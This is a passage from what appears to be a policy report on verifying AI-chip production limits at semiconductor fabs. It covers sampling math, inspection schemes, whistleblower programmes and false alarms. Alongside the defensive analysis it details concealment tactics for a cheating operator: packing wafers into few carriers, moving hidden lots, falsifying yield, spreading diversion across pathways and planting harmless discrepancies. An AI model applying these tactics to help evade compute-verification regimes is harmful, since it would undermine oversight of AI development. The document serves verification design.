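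Wafer-start accounting and utility metering catch the fewest pathways. They measure how much silicon enters the fab and how much work the fab does, but in four of the six pathways the operator declares all of the silicon and nearly all of the work. So however precise these measures are, they can't detect a false yield or a false label.

In every row of the table, the log audit catches the pathway only if a condition is met, usually that the operator makes a mistake. Operators do make mistakes, so the audit is worth running, but an inspectorate shouldn't count on it against a state that has had years to prepare. A die ID registry helps only after somebody finds a hidden chip.

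Floor sampling and witnessed destruction together cover every pathway. Sampling catches ghost lots, after-hours runs and mislabelled products. Witnessed destruction catches split lots, inflated scrap and falsified yield, provided that it covers single dies as well as whole wafers. These two groups roughly correspond to misuse of a declared plant and diversion of declared material, which the IAEA safeguards glossary lists as separate things to detect.

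Relying on only two measures is risky, because if one fails, three pathways open at once. Mask control and exit monitoring are the best backups for sampling, and exit monitoring also backs up the destruction of scrapped wafers. Counting high-bandwidth memory, which isn't one of the eight measures because it happens outside the fab, would back up all of them unless the state has its own memory maker or an old stockpile.

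Even the full set leaves two variants of mislabelling open: a false customer, and a missing security feature if inspectors don't run the chip.

### How many carriers to open

Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain that the IAEA judges a sample by the probability of finding at least one defective item, and that its formula approximates the exact calculation. The usual approximation is:

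*n = N(1 − b^(1/d))*

Here *N* is the number of items, *d* the number of defective ones, *b* the accepted chance of missing all of them, and *n* the number to check. The reference fab has about 6,000 lots on the floor, and a ghost-lot scheme that makes 100,000 dies a year has about 36 lots among them at any time. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, *b* is 0.05. The thirty-sixth root of 0.05 is about 0.920, so inspectors must check 8 per cent of the lots, or about 480. The exact calculation gives 478.

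Inspectors can open 40 carriers a month instead of all 480 in one visit, and over a year the chance of at least one find is 94 per cent. This is slightly lower than for a single visit because the lots on the floor move between months, and inspectors may draw the same one again.

| Time at 40 carriers a month | Chance of a find, 36 hidden lots | Chance of a find, 4 hidden lots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 21 per cent | 3 per cent |
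| 3 months | 51 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 6 months | 76 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 1 year | 94 per cent | 27 per cent |
| 2 years | Over 99 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 5 years | Over 99 per cent | 80 per cent |

Detection time matters because chips keep leaving the fab while inspectors look. In the larger scheme, the operator has an even chance of going undetected for about three months, long enough to obtain 25,000 dies. In the smaller one, it has a one-in-five chance of going undetected for five years, by which time it has 50,000. The IAEA acknowledges that it can't give absolute assurance, and expects the risk of early detection to deter states. Checking forty carriers a month would create that risk in the larger scheme but not in the smaller one.

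These odds assume that the hidden lots stay where inspectors can reach them, but an operator with some warning could move the lots. The next table shows how that would change the odds for a single visit.

| Hidden lots still within reach | Chance of a find with 480 carriers | Carriers needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 95 per cent | 480 |
| 18 | 78 per cent | 920 |
| 9 | 53 per cent | 1,700 |
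| 4 | 28 per cent | 3,160 |
| 0 | None | No number is enough |

Moving three-quarters of the hidden lots cuts the chance of detection to just over half. Opening more carriers would do little to offset this, but inspectors would gain more by arriving unannounced, halting vehicles and having a complete map of the building.

How the operator packs its wafers also changes *d*. The 36 lots hold 900 wafers. If the operator put five in each carrier, it would have 180 suspicious carriers, and inspectors would need to open only about 100. The operator therefore does best to pack the wafers into as few carriers as possible. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* similarly models a nuclear cheat as taking all the material from as few items as possible.

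Real carriers aren't all equally full, however, because engineers often split lots. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out that the common formula assumes items of equal weight, which is seldom quite true, and suggest how to adjust the sample. If only 4,000 of the reference fab's carriers were full and inspectors drew from those alone, they could find a full ghost lot by opening about 320 carriers instead of 480. The operator would respond by using half-empty carriers, so inspectors would have to sample some of those too.

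Sampling can also be combined with checks at the gate. Listner and colleagues calculate the combined effect by multiplying the chances that each measure misses a violation. Sampling forty carriers a month misses a scheme of 10,000 dies a year 73 per cent of the time, and opening one outgoing box in fifty misses it 74 per cent of the time. Together they miss it 54 per cent of the time, which is still poor. With 150 carriers a month and one box in ten, the chance of missing it falls to 6 per cent. Inspectors using only one of the checks would need to sample 360 carriers a month or open one box in five to do about as well.

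For comparison, Listner and colleagues assume a 10 per cent chance of missing a diversion at a declared nuclear site when every measure is in place. The combined checks meet that standard only if they fail independently. If the operator knows the date of the floor inspection and clears the building through the gate the day before, only the gate check is left.

### Spreading the theft across pathways

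A careful operator may use several pathways at once. Suppose it takes 25,000 dies a year through each of four pathways: ghost lots, inflated scrap, falsified yield and mislabelled products. Suppose inspectors run a separate random check for each pathway, large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting 100,000 dies taken that way.

Each check has a quarter as many hidden items to find, so it misses them all with probability 0.05^(1/4), or 47 per cent. All four checks miss with probability 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47, which is again 5 per cent. The operator gains nothing by dividing the items, because random checks detect individual items and the odds of detection depend on the total number of illicit ones.

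Spreading the undeclared dies across pathways does help the operator against checks that compare a total or a rate with an expected value, such as the scrap percentage, the number of exposures on a mask or the average yield. These values vary naturally, so inspectors raise an alarm only when the difference passes a threshold. For example, four such tests might each have a 95 per cent chance of detecting 100,000 undeclared dies and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the operator sends a quarter of the dies past each test, each has only about a 21 per cent chance of detecting them. The chance that at least one test raises an alarm is then 60 per cent, compared with 19 per cent at a fab making no undeclared chips.

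An inspectorate can respond by testing at a point that all the pathways share. All 100,000 dies still need memory, so the memory balance shows the same excess of about 6 per cent whether the operator used one method or four. Inspectors can also combine a material balance test with item checks, and an IAEA technical manual includes calculations of the overall chance of detecting a target amount when they use both.

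The four checks will not be equally strong, so the operator can be expected to concentrate its theft where inspectors look least. If inspectors open carriers and count scrapped wafers but never retest rejected dies or count them at the cutting stage, all 100,000 dies will leave through falsified yield. An inspectorate gains little by raising one check from 95 to 99 per cent while another pathway stays open.

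### How many people have to keep quiet

Using four pathways also means telling more people. The next table estimates how many people would have to know about the undeclared production, and who they would be. The numbers are guesses based on how each pathway works, because no published case includes any.

| Pathway | Departments involved | People who must know | Outside firms that might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
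| Ghost lots | Factory software, planning, purchasing, test, shipping | 20 to 40 | Blank-wafer maker or reclaimer |
| After-hours runs | The same, plus equipment maintenance | 25 to 50 | The same, and machine makers' service staff |
| Split lots | Process engineering, factory software, scrap store, test | 10 to 30 | Scrap recycler |
| Inflated scrap | Final measurement, scrap store, shipping | 5 to 20 | Scrap recycler, an outside test site |
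| Falsified yield | Wafer test | 5 to 10 | The plant that cuts the wafers, the chip's designer |
| Mislabelled products | Planning, masks, test | 10 to 30 | The chip's designer, the supposed customer |

All six pathways also need a packaging line, a source of memory and a data centre. If these belong to the same state as the fab, the firms running them are no obstacle, but their staff might still reveal the undeclared production.

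NIST, the American standards agency, has published a method for thinking about conspiracies in the chip supply chain. Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, follow a chip from concept and design through manufacturing, testing and use to the end of its life. Their analysis has five steps:

1. Identify what the adversary wants.
2. Identify the threats that would serve that aim.
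3. Work out at which stages someone could carry them out.
4. Judge how much worse the threat becomes when people at several stages work together.
5. Decide which stages to secure, weighing cost against security.

The fourth step rates the threat on a scale from 0 to 10. The analysts set it at 10 when every relevant party conspires, then remove one party at a time and judge how far the threat falls. In their example of a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit slipped into a chip, the threat falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer, so the designer is the more dangerous conspirator. Rekhi and colleagues warn that the scale only ranks combinations of conspirators and doesn't measure how much worse one is than another.

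Rekhi and colleagues use Trojans and design theft as their examples, and neither involves making uncounted chips. Applied to hidden production, their method gives a different order for securing the stages. An honest designer doesn't hinder a ghost lot much, since the fab already has the masks, but does stop a falsified yield if the chips stay locked until the designer issues a key. Removing the memory maker hinders every pathway, because the operator is left with only bare dies, so memory is the first stage an inspectorate should secure. Wafer test probably comes second. Rekhi and colleagues also call testing critical, but because a corrupt tester would let Trojans through.

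The method leaves out an important trade-off, which is that each extra conspirator makes the scheme more capable but also more likely to leak. If each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance a year of telling an inspector, independently of the others, a group of eight has about an 8 per cent chance of exposure in one year and 33 per cent over five years. The figures are 26 and 78 per cent for a group of thirty, and 45 and 95 per cent for a group of sixty, which a four-pathway scheme might need. The 1 per cent is an invented figure. If the workforce is frightened and the chance is 0.1 per cent instead, a group of thirty has an 86 per cent chance of keeping the secret for five years.

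Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and say these measures can check claims about chip production, among other things. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious. It notes that such programmes are simple, have precedents and need no new technology, but that their success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A state could limit the scheme to a few well-vetted people and watch them closely.

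The same paper has several suggestions that would suit a fab:

- Employees meet inspectors regularly and in person, and every visit lasts equally long, so that nobody can tell who said something.
- Inspectors let employees see, in private, what their employer has declared about their own work.
- Inspectors check that the people who appear really do the jobs they claim, since an operator might send impostors.
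- Whistleblowers receive a reward only after someone has confirmed their claim independently, which discourages invented accusations.

TSMC has around 100,000 employees, so visits would have to concentrate on the most relevant ones, who for a fab are listed in the second column of the table. Showing employees the declaration would be especially useful against a false yield. A test engineer who knows that an average wafer has 28 working dies, and reads that the company declared 25, would learn of a deception he may have unknowingly taken part in. An operator could still hide the true figure from everyone except the few people who rig the program.

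Changes to masks are also hard to keep secret. A manufacturing specialist interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks, because software enforces approvals and several people have to sign off. This makes it harder to secretly disconnect the lock on an AI chip or add an extra die to the mask field. Falsified yield most needs a physical check, because it requires no new mask and involves the fewest people.

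Hidden chips eventually involve more people than those who made them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the people who would know about an undeclared data centre, including builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers, purchasing clerks and the engineers who run AI systems on it. It warns that automation may shrink the engineering teams. A whistleblower programme limited to the fab would miss most of these people.

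### When an honest fab looks guilty

An inspectorate can make two kinds of error. It can miss a violation, or it can raise an alarm over a state that has done nothing wrong. Listner and colleagues call the probability of a false alarm α and include it in their game between state and inspectorate. An honest state that sets off an alarm suffers some cost *f*, perhaps a humiliating investigation or lost customers. As before, *d* is the value of successful cheating and *b* the cost of being caught. Compliance is then the better choice only if the chance of detection exceeds:

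*(d + fα) / (b + d)*

If *b* is four times *d* and there are no false alarms, a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Now suppose a false alarm harms the state as much as successful cheating would benefit it, and an honest state is almost certain to suffer one each year. The required chance of detection then doubles to 40 per cent, because a state that expects to be accused even when it complies has less reason to comply.

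A carelessly designed set of checks can be almost certain to raise a false alarm at an honest fab within a year. Suppose inspectors make eight statistical comparisons a month, such as scrap rates, exposure counts and memory deliveries, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. These 96 tests a year would produce about five false alarms at an honest fab, and the chance of a year without any is less than 1 per cent.

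To cut the chance of a false alarm over the whole year to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to set each test's threshold high enough to give a false alarm only once in about 2,000 uses. The smallest diversion that a single test could reliably detect would then be 50 per cent larger. This is a strong argument for using few statistical tests and choosing them well.

Physical checks also produce innocent discrepancies. Carriers at TSMC often didn't match the factory's records in 2002, and nobody has published a current error rate. If one carrier in a hundred held a wafer too many or too few, opening 480 a year would reveal about five mismatches. Inspectors can often settle such a mismatch within the day by examining the wafers. They may argue for months about an unexpectedly low yield, because it leaves them nothing physical to examine.

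*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists responses to an ambiguous finding in increasing order of severity. Each has an equivalent at a fab:

1. Inspectors ask for an explanation, preferably through a standing commission of experts from both sides. Arms-control studies have found such commissions helpful.
2. They investigate the suspicious area more intensively. At a fab they might open every carrier in one bay, or cut fifty scrapped wafers instead of ten.
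3. They ask for access that the agreement normally protects, such as the tester's program or exact yields.
4. They demand a pause. At a fab this could mean holding all outgoing boxes at the gate, which is far cheaper than stopping the line and spoiling wafers between steps.
5. The other parties impose part of a penalty, or threaten one, although the evidence is incomplete.

Extra inspections take up the operator's time, so they also give an honest fab a reason to keep tidy records. Partial penalties are meant to deter a state from building up a large violation out of many small, ambiguous ones, which is how an operator would use four pathways at once. The operator could also create harmless discrepancies on purpose so that inspectors get used to accepting its explanations.

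Counting missing wafers as production would avoid some of these disputes, but that rule doesn't work for surplus wafers. The operator would need to explain an unlisted carrier full of AI dies, and the parties should agree in advance how long the operator has to do so.

### Does tracking work at any threshold?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to be the first measure to fail as AI systems come to need fewer chips. But they consider tracking "in principle threshold-agnostic", because inspectors follow every new chip from fabrication to a monitored facility. It therefore doesn't matter whether a violation needs 100,000 chips or 100. Where inspectors can't track a fab, production there stops.

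Once inspectors have counted the chips, one missing from a registered group of 100 is as easy to notice as one missing from a group of 100,000. But tracking begins with the fab's count, and the chance of discovering a false count depends heavily on how many dies it omits. With forty carriers a month, the yearly chance of catching a ghost-lot scheme falls from 94 per cent for 100,000 dies to 27 per cent for 10,000 and about 3 per cent for 1,000, which need fewer than two lots a year.

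Stopping production at fabs that inspectors can't track doesn't solve this, because a fab with consistent false records looks trackable. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the parties carry out each solution successfully, and say they haven't modelled how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Their conclusion is therefore better read as describing what tracking could do if the count were reliable.

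Searches for data centres are weak at the same scale of diversion as checks at the fab. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites and other methods can mostly find undisguised facilities of about 10,000 H100s or more, but can't rule out deliberately hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000. An operator that hides 10,000 dies a year would reach the middle of that range in five years. An inspectorate that relies on either check to catch what the other misses would have to strengthen at least one of them.

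### Could intelligence agencies know the total within 5 per cent?

Another hopeful argument relies on outside estimates instead of inspections. In an online forum discussion of a US-China agreement, one participant thought that each country's intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other's chip total to within 5 per cent, and that this would be enough for a minimal deal. The participant reasoned partly that states wouldn't start hiding chips until late, so ordinary business records would exist.

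Another participant doubted this, because two public estimates of Huawei's 2025 production differ by 50 per cent and agencies may not do much better than independent researchers in the next few years. The participant also gave the example of a state that agrees to destroy 90 per cent of its chips when the other side has missed 5 per cent of the original stock. The state would keep 15 per cent of its chips instead of 10.

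A 5 per cent margin of error is a very loose standard for detecting hidden production. The scheme that yields 100,000 dies uses 0.6 per cent of the reference fab's wafer starts. An estimate of those starts with a 5 per cent margin could be off by 30,000 wafers, enough for 840,000 defect-free AI dies.

An estimate of AI dies alone would be more useful, because the same scheme would account for about 6 per cent of the fab's AI output. If the estimate were within 5 per cent of the true figure 95 times in 100, an agency that compared it with the declaration would have about a 75 per cent chance of noticing the missing dies, with a 5 per cent risk of accusing an honest fab. If the 5 per cent margin applied to the total for a country with five such fabs, that chance would fall to about 12 per cent. To estimate AI dies to within 5 per cent from wafer counts, the agency would need to know the die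 yield to within about two percentage points, but public estimates for one Nvidia processor range from 40 to 70 per cent.

Worldwide, a 5 per cent gap is larger still, at about a million AI chips, or ten years of the larger scheme's output. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, which leaves 22 per cent untraced. They think researchers could trace much of the rest and reduce the gap to about 5 per cent.

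The assumption about late concealment may hold for the opening balance, but it fails once a limit gives the operator a reason to falsify its records.

Intelligence agencies may be more useful for finding a lead than for estimating how many undeclared chips were made. A recruited test engineer or an intercepted order for memory could show inspectors where to look, and they would then work out the number by searching one bay or one scrap store. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself.
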